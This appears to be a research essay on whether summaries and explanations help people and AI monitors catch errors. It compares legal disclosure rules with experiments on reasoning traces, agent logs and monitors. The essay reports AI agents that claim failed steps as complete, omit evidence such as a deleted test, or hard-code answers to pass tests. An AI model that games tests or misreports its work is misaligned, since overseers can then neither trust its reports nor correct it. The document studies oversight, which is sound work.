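*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets has criticized a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group objects that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation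 B already meets most of the first demand. Audits would add more, because an auditor could compare the reasons given in notices to applicants with the model that produced the decisions.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them a loan or an account, and provide a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

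A full list of data would include the wrong date of the house move, but the applicant might have to find it among hundreds of entries, and the list would not show which entries mattered. The federal notice gives the main reasons for the decision but would not reveal the wrong date. The two should work better together than either does alone, because the applicant could look up the data behind each of the four reasons in the notice.

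### Pension summaries that must be clear and accurate

In the US, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires employers' benefit plans to give members a summary of the plan's terms. Under the U.S. Code provision headed *Summary plan description*, the summary must be "calculated to be understood by the average plan participant" and "sufficiently accurate and comprehensive to reasonably apprise" members of their rights and obligations. These requirements for simplicity and completeness can conflict.

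Wiedenbeck (2017), in *Reducing the Burden and Increasing the Effectiveness of Mandated Disclosures*, describes the two criteria as making the information usable and correct. *Unbelievable* (Wiedenbeck, 2022) explains that Congress did not just have plans publish everything because few workers have the skills to evaluate a complex retirement or health plan from its full terms. ERISA instead calls for a selected and organised account that workers can use to plan their careers and finances.

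The statute requires the employer to include certain facts in a summary, among them the circumstances in which a member could lose benefits or be refused them. An employer promoting its plan would be most tempted to omit those circumstances.

The detailed rules are in a Department of Labor regulation, *Style and format of summary plan description* (1977). As reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024), it requires administrators to consider the education of typical members and the complexity of the plan, which usually means cutting jargon and long sentences. It also forbids them to play down limits on benefits or present those limits less prominently than the benefits. A summary that put every exclusion in small print on the last page would therefore break the rules even if it omitted nothing.

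*How Readable Are Summary Plan Descriptions For Health Care Plans?* (2006), by the Employee Benefit Research Institute, examined summaries for 40 health plans and found that they often presented important information at a reading level that may be too high for the average member. The study is old, and it looked only at the summaries' wording, so it cannot show how many readers misunderstood their benefits.

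### When a summary conflicts with the plan

In *CIGNA v. Amara* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered what happens when a summary misleads plan members. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*, the insurer CIGNA paid its retired employees an annuity based on salary and length of service until 1998, then switched to a lump sum built up from annual contributions and interest. A trial court found that CIGNA had misled employees about the change and kept them from learning how the old and new benefits differed. It ordered the company to pay more than the new plan's written terms provided.

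The federal government supported the employees, arguing in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* that people who could show likely harm should receive what the summary had promised.

The Supreme Court ruled that a summary's wording is not itself enforceable as part of the plan. If it were, the Court reasoned in a passage quoted in McGuireWoods' *CIGNA v. Amara*, administrators might "sacrifice simplicity and comprehensibility" and write summaries in lawyers' language. The employees still had a remedy, because the Court held that another section of ERISA allows judges to change a plan's terms to correct false or unlawful disclosures, as SCOTUSblog's *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* explains. All eight participating justices agreed on the result, though two did not join the reasoning.

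The appeals court later upheld the changes to CIGNA's plan. It added that an error in a communication does not automatically entitle members to such a remedy, according to the National Law Review's *Amara Decision Affirms Broad Equitable Remedy for Inaccurate SPD*. Because the trial court had found fraud, the appeals court did not need to decide how serious an honest mistake would have to be to justify one.

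The Supreme Court's worry about incentives is reasonable, because a writer who is liable for every imprecise phrase will add qualifications until the summary is as long as the original. But a writer who faces no consequences has little reason to correct a convenient false impression. *Amara* sets the threshold between these extremes, which protects honest simplification but leaves members to bear the losses from many honest errors. The ruling also helps only people who discover that the summary was wrong, and most members probably never compare it with the plan.

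### Summaries of secret evidence

The law has stricter tests for summaries in criminal trials, where a misleading one could send someone to prison. The US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors ask a judge to replace classified information with a summary, or with a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge may allow this only if the replacement gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence as the classified information would.

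This is a functional test, because it depends on what the defendant can do with the summary. A summary might accurately report everything an informant said about a defendant but omit that the police paid the informant. If the defence depends on showing that the informant is unreliable, the summary leaves out the most useful fact.

If the judge finds that the summary fails the test and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can dismiss the charges. Prosecutors therefore have a reason, which a lender or a pension administrator may lack, to write a summary that preserves the defence.

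In the United Kingdom, the leading case is *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2009. It concerned control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of people suspected of involvement in terrorism. The government could rely on evidence that the suspect never saw. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate saw this evidence on the suspect's behalf but could not normally discuss it with them afterwards.

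The judges ruled that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions, but need not learn the details or sources of the evidence. But if the disclosed case consists only of general assertions, and the government relies decisively on the secret material, the hearing is unfair however convincing that material is.

The House of Lords was following a ruling from earlier that year by the European Court of Human Rights, which illustrated the difference with an example. A suspect told that they attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates may be able to use those details to produce an alibi, even without knowing who reported them. Someone told only that they have been involved in terrorism can do little more than deny it.

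Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, defended this minimum on the ground that judges will often be unable to know whether a suspect could answer the evidence. Suspicion may rest on a misreading of events that have an innocent explanation only the suspect can supply. He was replying to the serious argument that disclosure would appear to make no difference if a judge had read all the evidence and was sure the suspect could not answer it. The writer of a summary for an overseer has a difficulty similar to the judge's, since the reader may know something that the writer does not.

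### How the tests differ

| Law | What the short version must achieve | What it may leave out | Who can compare it with the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | The formula and most of the steps | A regulator or court, if there is a dispute |
| Regulation B | Give the specific principal reasons | Minor factors, and how or why each reason counted | Mainly the lender and its regulators |
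| ERISA | Be understandable, accurate and reasonably comprehensive | Detail that members do not need to know their rights | Members, who can request the plan documents |
| US classified evidence law | Preserve substantially the same ability to make a defence | Anything that would not materially help the defence | The judge, before allowing the summary |
| *AF (No 3)* | Let the person answer the allegations | Sources and detailed evidence | The judge and the special advocate |

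Of the two tests for secret evidence, the American one is stricter. It requires a summary to leave the suspect nearly as well off as full disclosure would. The British test sets only a minimum, so a hearing can count as fair even if the suspect is considerably worse off than with the full evidence. The American test is the better model for an overseer because it is close to the standard that an omission matters if restoring it could change the overseer's verdict. Researchers can test that by giving some readers the shortened explanation and others the full one, then comparing their verdicts.

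This test takes a lot of work to apply, however, because a judge has to read both the summary and the source and consider what a particular defendant might do with each. That is feasible for one trial, but not for the millions of refusal notices that lenders send or for every report by a coding agent. Rules about content, such as ERISA's list of required items, are much easier to check, but they work only for the kinds of omission that the people who wrote the rules anticipated.

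There is little direct evidence on whether any of these notices help people find errors. Readability studies such as EBRI's measure how easy a notice is to read, but a reader can understand a statement without realizing it is false. Neither Regulation B nor ERISA requires anyone to test a notice by planting a mistake in the records and checking whether readers find it.

In at least one case, that of CK, the recipient could tell from an explanation that it was faulty. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated good credit, but the phone company had just refused her a €10 contract because of bad credit. She could see this conflict without knowing the formula. An applicant whose notice reads only "length of residence" cannot make this kind of comparison, because the notice does not state the length the lender used.

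## How well overseers find errors with full, shortened and no explanations

To test how well AI explanations help overseers find mistakes, researchers have varied what overseers see and counted the errors they catch. In most of these experiments, explanations raised overseers' trust or confidence more than their ability to catch mistakes.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York prices. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and some people saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's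 answers had to come from how the model was presented. Another group had no model.

For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the prediction. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. They would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely, because the model's predictions were on average better than their own estimates.

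The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms got a prediction $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who saw the formula had the information needed to spot this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not see it. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction. A repeat with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States produced similar results.

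In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning that there would be a model. Seeing the formula afterwards did not significantly affect how well they corrected the inflated predictions. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again did worse if they saw the formula, but with the warning, the formula made no significant difference.

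Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to information overload: the numbers in the formula drew attention away from the apartment. This fits the effect of the warning and the third experiment, where people who had already priced an apartment must have looked at it. Another possible cause in the first two experiments is that people who saw the formula could predict the inflated figure, and may have stuck to that prediction once they had entered it. The fourth experiment left out the prediction step and the effect remained, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

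One weakness of the overload account is that the formula in the fourth experiment had only two features. If the amount of information was the problem, people in the earlier experiments should have caught clearly fewer mistakes with eight features than with two, but the number of features had no strong effect. Nobody measured where people were looking. The formula may instead have made the prediction seem justified, an effect that a warning would also weaken. The experiments covered one type of model and one task, and the participants were laypeople.

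The researchers themselves used the formula to predict errors. They read it, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. A formula may therefore help someone who audits a model before its release, even if it distracts someone who has to judge one case after another.

### Answers with a trace, a summary or neither

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested reasoning traces and summaries on people who had to decide whether an AI's answer was right. The participants had finished high school, and each judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement, though few could have solved the questions themselves. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups.

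The paper gives each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. Since half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught, so

wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted.

For the full trace, this is 2 × 60.4% − 76.0% = 44.8%.

| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
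|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| A summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% |
| The full trace | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53.1% |

Random guessing would catch half of the wrong answers, and only one group did better. The full trace made people much more willing to accept right answers but no better at catching wrong ones. The summary made little difference to either.

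The paper concludes that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That group caught the most wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could explain the differences in the last column. The full trace may have helped too, since 42% of the answers people accepted after reading it were wrong, compared with 47% when they saw only the answer. An overseer who cares most about the quality of approved answers would count that as a small improvement.

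Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a much larger experiment, but on solving problems instead of judging answers. In it, 559 people answered ten reasoning questions like those in US law school admission tests, with an AI assistant's help. One group saw only the assistant's answers, and another saw each answer with a short summary of the assistant's reasoning. The third group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer.

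| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they had answered correctly | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries therefore raised trust without improving performance. This comparison is sound because both groups used GPT-5. GPT-5's full traces are not available, so the group with full traces used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, which makes its lower score harder to interpret. The length of gpt-oss-20b's traces, its writing style or the extra button could each have lowered the score.

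Scores on these questions measure error detection only indirectly, because a person who rejects a wrong answer gets no credit if they then choose another wrong option. The researchers picked questions on which each model got five right and five wrong, so anyone who copied every answer would score about 5. The amount by which a score exceeds 5 is roughly the number of AI errors the person corrected, minus the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones. On average this was 1.2 for people who saw only answers, 1.1 for those with summaries and 0.5 for those with full traces, out of five errors they could have corrected.

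### Reviewing an agent's work

Errors in agents' logs can also be hard to find, because the error may be in a single step among dozens. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

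In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once, with access to a step-by-step trace, screenshots and summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained only two.

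The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished run, with the full trace still available. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, another was a short text that linked the agent's claims to screenshots, and the third was a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The ranking is tentative because each design was tested on different tasks and each percentage is based on about two dozen judgements.

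People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that the agent did one of them badly. But people also struggled when a summary included too little about the process. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification and four times with the flowchart.

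For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the specification directly to the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) with the original interface and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the study's published averages imply that both additional correct judgements were about correct answers.

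Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but the study was too small to establish that the new interface was faster. Participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The size of this increase is also very uncertain, but it is worrying because an overseer who feels sure is less likely to ask for a second opinion.

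The checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand, following the agent's account of its work, so the interface showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. Checklists written by a language model from the trace could easily have the same problem. However, the study may understate how much the interface would help in ordinary use. Participants were free to use the web, and many did the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either interface.

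### Reasoning formats that people prefer

How a model lays out its reasoning can also affect how well people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, then inserted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for the errors and said which format they liked best.

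| Format | Preferred overall | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

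People most often preferred explanations that began with a plan, but with that format they found far fewer of the faulty steps than with plain reasoning and raised more false alarms. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. A company that chose its format based on what users preferred could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

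The percentages make the differences between formats look more certain than they are. Each participant checked one problem for errors in all six formats. Only some of the versions contained errors, so participants could have found an error by comparing them. Each percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements. For one type of question, the researchers inserted errors into only two of the formats, so the mix of errors differed between formats.

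Even so, participants given plain reasoning found most of the inserted errors, whereas readers of DeepSeek-R1's full traces caught fewer than half of its wrong answers. The difficulty of the material probably explains much of this difference. Some of Lim and colleagues' problems needed only arithmetic, which most adults can check line by line, but few recent high school graduates can check answers to an engineering entrance exam that way.

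### Monitors that have the correct answer

Monitors do not get bored, and developers can give them an answer key. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, a key helped monitors reject wrong answers but not find faulty steps behind right ones, and an overall score can hide this. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had a right answer but a faulty step. A simple program that compared each final answer with the key would catch all 83 wrong answers, miss all 24 of the other faulty solutions and pass every sound one. Its balanced accuracy would be

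½ × (83/107 + 130/130) ≈ 0.89.

The monitors averaged 0.80 with the key. A program that didn't use the reasoning at all would therefore have scored higher, and anyone who saw only its score might think it was good at checking arguments.

For the 24 solutions with correct answers, monitors' error detection rate was 8 percentage points lower with the key than without it, though the true effect could be anywhere from a 20-point drop to a 3-point rise. The instructions had warned monitors that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. This is the least certain part of the study because the group is small and the lead author had to settle the correct label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

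The researchers also gave monitors a false answer key for 50 sound solutions, and the share that monitors flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the supposed error at a step within the reasoning instead of objecting to the conclusion. An overseer would probably find a complaint about a specific step more convincing than a statement that the answer did not match.

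*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models did not use most of the errors in their traces to derive the final answer, often because they abandoned the line of reasoning that contained the error. A monitor that reported every error would therefore overwhelm its overseer with harmless ones. But a monitor that checked only conclusions would pass an agent that reached an acceptable result by unacceptable means.

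Li and colleagues gave a jury of language models even more information. The jury's three OpenAI models graded other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code, and for each analysis they had the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect, the jury labelled only four incorrect.

The jury also had a "partially correct" label, which it used more than twice as often as people did. An overseer who treated anything short of "correct" as a warning would therefore have caught some of the other 30. But on the simpler question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury was not significantly more accurate than always answering yes. When the researchers required it to quote code as evidence for each condition of a flaw, it instead accepted almost nothing.

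One of the analyses the jury accepted unanimously concerned a program in C, a language that uses a null character to mark the end of a piece of text. According to the model, null characters inside the text would make the program underestimate the text's length, reserve too little memory and overflow it. The function that measures the text does stop at the first null character, but the functions that copy the text stop there too, so the program never copies more than it measured. Two human reviewers rejected the claim.

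### Length, skill and misplaced trust

An overseer can miss an error because the evidence is buried in too much text, because they do not recognise it when they see it, or because they have already decided to trust the output. Shortening an explanation helps with the first problem, but can leave the other two unchanged or make them worse.

People often complain about long explanations. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing faulty reasoning found the traces long and repetitive, and lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated DeepSeek-R1's traces as harder to understand than summaries of them. Neither finding shows that length made anyone miss an error.

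*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn et al., 2026) offers better evidence that presentation matters. Eight people answered questions about agents' logs in two interfaces that contained the same kinds of information. With the better organised one, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. The questions were factual, such as which files an agent had produced. The results show that organising evidence well, without cutting any of it, helps people find it, but not that it helps them recognise an error.

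The length of full traces may also explain less of the poor performance with them than it seems to. In the law-school experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people with full traces rated their workload at 45 out of 100, compared with 44 for people with only the answers. About a tenth of the full-trace group described the traces as a burden, while 35% said they had mostly relied on the AI for answers. This suggests that for many people, the problem was more a failure to read the traces critically than being overwhelmed by them.

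Lack of skill best explains the jury's failure. A security expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury scored about 0.15. Skill also affects which explanation is useful. In the entrance-exam study, traces and summaries seemed to help most when people were familiar with a problem, and arguments for and against helped most when they doubted they could solve it.

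Even experts may not agree on where an error is in very hard material. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between language models. When both found an error in a solution, they named the same step only 51% of the time. Some of a monitor's apparent lack of skill may therefore be uncertainty about the right verdict.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The clearest evidence that trust can cause overreliance comes from the physics monitors, which caught far fewer errors when told that a wrong answer was correct. Trust can also persist after a reader notices a problem, as it did among the clinicians who rated spun abstracts as less rigorous but still rated the treatments more highly.

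Similarly, one participant checking aquarium prices noticed that the agent had not used the official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

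## How much can be dropped before errors go unseen

Overseers often miss an error even when the explanation contains the evidence for it. Shortening the explanation can therefore help or harm them, depending on how much evidence it removes and how much better they read what remains. We can separate these two effects by starting with a reader who never overlooks anything.

### What an ideal reader can learn from a summary

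A reader who understands every text perfectly and always draws the right conclusion from it cannot learn more about an error from a summary written only from a reasoning trace than from the trace itself. Anyone who has the trace could write the same summary and judge that instead. Information theorists call this limit the data processing inequality.

*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies it to a model used to diagnose why a pupil got an algebra question wrong. If the model has only the question and the pupil's answer, writing more reasoning adds no information about the pupil's misconception, but seeing the pupil's working could. Likewise, a summariser can give an ideal reader new information by rerunning an agent's tests, but not by only rewriting the trace.

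Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate a limit on how much a trace can help. X is the prompt, Z is the trace, and Y is the property an overseer wants to detect, such as whether a model's code cheats on its tests. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal reader gains by seeing the trace as well as the prompt, then

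0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for a reader who already has the prompt. The formula gives it in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

The same bound holds for a summary S, with I(Y; S | X) in place of I(Y; Z | X), and the data processing inequality ensures that I(Y; S | X) is no larger. If a trace carries 0.02 nats about Y, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A summary that keeps a quarter of that information can raise accuracy by at most 10 points, and one that keeps none of it cannot raise accuracy at all, however much detail it gives about the rest of the run.

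This can easily happen, because most of a trace is about other things. Anwar and colleagues divide what a trace reveals about the model's output, O, into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first part covers the property the overseer cares about, and the second covers everything else. The coding agent's list of 16 converted tests, for example, describes in detail the file the agent produced but omits the test it deleted.

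How much information an overseer needs also depends on how sure they have to be. If the prompt leaves the odds of cheating even, the overseer starts with one bit of uncertainty. Anwar and colleagues calculate that the trace must then supply at least 0.12 bits for a reader to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%. A summary that has lost most of the relevant information may therefore help an overseer decide which runs to examine first, but it cannot support a near-certain verdict.

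These results assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so they may not apply to properties of the reasoning itself, such as whether the model suspected it was being tested.

### Why real readers may do better with less

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses encrypted messages to show how real readers differ from ideal ones. An intercepted message may contain an opponent's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message adds nothing for an ideal reader, who could already work out the plans, but it makes them readable to everyone else. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that such processing creates no information but can make existing information more usable. A good summary can likewise make a log with hundreds of steps more usable.

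Anwar and colleagues trace the errors of real monitors to two sources. They treat monitoring as two tasks: predicting from the trace what the model will output, and judging whether that output has the property Y. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting the output, and elicitation error is its error in judging the output. Compared with an ideal reader of the same trace, a monitor loses at most

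√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

in accuracy. Both errors are averages of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In one experiment, a model could see two of the three tests for its code, and could cheat by writing code that worked only for those two. Suppose its trace includes a plan to "handle the given cases directly". If a monitor fails to interpret this as hard-coding the answers, it has an information gap. If it interprets the plan correctly but classifies hard-coding as a legitimate solution, it makes an elicitation error.

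A summary can reduce the information gap by putting obscure reasoning into plain words, and it can reduce elicitation error by drawing attention to the step that matters. Despite its name, the information gap does not include evidence missing from the text. If a summary leaves out the sentence about the given cases, even an ideal monitor may be unable to detect the cheating.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide their reasoning in code. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. Nine language models read transcripts in which an assistant might have given one customer another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these leaks without false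 alarms, but the models averaged 60.9% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

Xu then told seven of the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind, and their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the leaked value looked just like the customer's own data, the same advice left them at about 50%. No advice could have helped in that case, because nothing in the transcript distinguished a leak from a correct answer.

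Shorter texts can help in practice too. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that automated monitors often do better with less information about an agent. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small language models condense long documents for a larger model that answered questions about them. With the best summaries of patient histories, accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than when GPT-4o read the full records. Summaries of financial filings recovered 97% of GPT-4o's accuracy.

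However, these summarisers knew the question before they wrote the summary. When an overseer is looking for an unknown error, the summariser has no such question. Even with the question, summarisers sometimes failed, and in 30.4% of their errors they left out details needed for the answer.

### A simple model of the trade-off

A model with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Let r be the chance that a text keeps the evidence of an error, and let a be the chance that the reader notices that evidence if it is there. The chance of catching the error is r × a.

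| What the overseer reads | r | a | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 1.00 | 0.30 | 30% |
| One-page summary | 0.70 | 0.80 | 56% |
| One-line summary | 0.20 | 0.95 | 19% |

The page loses almost a third of the evidence, but overseers still catch nearly twice as many errors with it as with the log. The single line is the easiest to read, but overseers catch the fewest errors with it. The page is better than the log only when r × 0.80 is greater than 0.30, so the break-even value of r is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375.

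This threshold is higher for monitors that are better at reading full logs. If a new monitor noticed 60% of the errors in full logs and still noticed 80% of those on a page, the page would need to keep at least 75% of the errors (r ≥ 0.75). The monitor would then catch fewer errors with the page in the table than with the full log, so a summary that helps today's monitor may make a better one miss more errors.

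The log itself may also lack evidence. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that only 32.9% of a model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems contained a false equation that a checker could locate. In the rest, every equation was true, but the model had often misread the question or followed the wrong plan. In one solution it multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, a step the problem didn't require. Someone who saw only the working might not notice this. Such gaps lower the catch rate for both the log and the page, so the page still has to keep 37.5% of the evidence the log does contain.

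Reading time can matter more than either of these. If an overseer could read every page but only one log in ten, reading logs would catch 3% of all errors, and the page would need an r of only about 0.04 to match that. Reading a few random logs in full would still be a useful check on the pages.

Agents' reports give some idea of realistic values for r. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model thousands of questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks. It scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the agents' reports. On questions that two other models rated as relevant to supervision, it scored 91.4% and 55.3%. With only the reports, the model gave about 60% as many correct answers as with the full record, which would be well above the break-even point in the illustration.

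This is only a rough guide to r, because it covers all kinds of facts and not just evidence of errors. It also gives little information about a, since readers could tell from each question what to look for. In one case, an agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other device instead of a normal logout. Its reports did not convey this, so a supervisor who relied on them would have had no reason to ask about it.

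Evidence must also be detailed enough to use. Human annotators judged that in more than half of the losses, the report included the matter but with too little detail to answer the question. When Xu and colleagues added only a mention of the missing facts to reports, scores did not improve. Adding the supporting evidence raised scores by about 19 points more than a mention did. The phrase "some tests needed changes" in a summary should therefore not count as keeping the evidence of a deleted test.

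### Rare errors, costly errors and false alarms

The simple model counts only caught errors, so it would give a perfect score to an overseer who rejected everything. A fuller comparison also needs the share of runs that are faulty (p), the cost of missing an error (C), the cost of a false alarm (K), and the share of sound runs that readers wrongly flag (f). The page's break-even point becomes

r = a_log / a_page + (1 − p) × K × (f_page − f_log) / (p × C × a_page).

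If readers of both texts raise the same number of false alarms, the second term is zero, and the choice doesn't depend on how rare errors are or how much harm they do. Otherwise, these factors can reverse the choice. In the following examples, a false alarm takes one hour of work and the values of a are the same as before.

| Faulty runs | Cost of a missed error | False alarms on sound runs | r the page needs |
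|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Any | Equal | 0.375 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 hours | 2 points higher with the page | 0.62 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 hours | 2 points higher with the page | 0.40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 hours | 2 points higher with the page | No value is enough |
| 1 in 100 | 10 hours | 2 points higher with the log | 0.13 |

When errors are rare, sound runs far outnumber faulty ones, so a small difference in false alarms can outweigh all the errors caught. False alarms matter less when errors do serious harm, and the threshold moves back towards 0.375. But even a page that outperforms the log may not be good enough then, because it still misses 44% of errors. Reading both would catch about 69% if the two readings were independent. That assumption is optimistic, because a reassuring page could make someone read the log less carefully.

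Long logs can cause many false alarms. If a monitor checks each step separately and wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it will flag 64% of sound runs that are 50 steps long. Yeadon and colleagues, who tested step-by-step monitoring, warn of this build-up. In their test, monitoring step by step also missed slightly more faulty solutions than reading each solution whole (42.2% against 38.3%). In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found that standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones once the text exceeded 30,000 tokens.

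Avoiding false alarms can also mean missing more errors. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a rule-based monitor raised no false alarms at its strictest setting but caught only 11.3% of failures. A fair comparison between a summary and a log therefore has to report both errors caught and false alarms.

### Summaries that drop the steps that went wrong

The r that matters is the one for faulty runs, and it may be far below a summary's average coverage. Suppose the page keeps 70% of decision-relevant content on average, but keeps the evidence of the error in only 30% of faulty runs. Overseers then catch 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of errors, fewer than they would with the log. If one run in 100 is faulty, coverage of 70.4% on sound runs keeps the average at 70%, so the average would not reveal the problem.

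This pattern is likely when agents summarise their own work, because an agent that has made a mistake often does not know it. In 41 of the 68 failed runs in which Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error, an agent had received that evidence but never mentioned it. A summary based on what the agents wrote would leave that evidence out. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

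*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on long projects. The agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without naming any failing check or missing requirement, and they did the same for 73% of successful steps. Such a report is therefore only weak evidence that the step succeeded, since 57% of steps reported this way had failed, compared with 65% of all steps.

The two Claude models disclosed gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, but no other model did so in more than 37%. With the invented values of a, a report with an r of 0.68 would do much better than the log, and one with an r of 0.37 would do slightly worse. The real values of r may be lower, because an agent can disclose one gap and omit the one that caused the failure.

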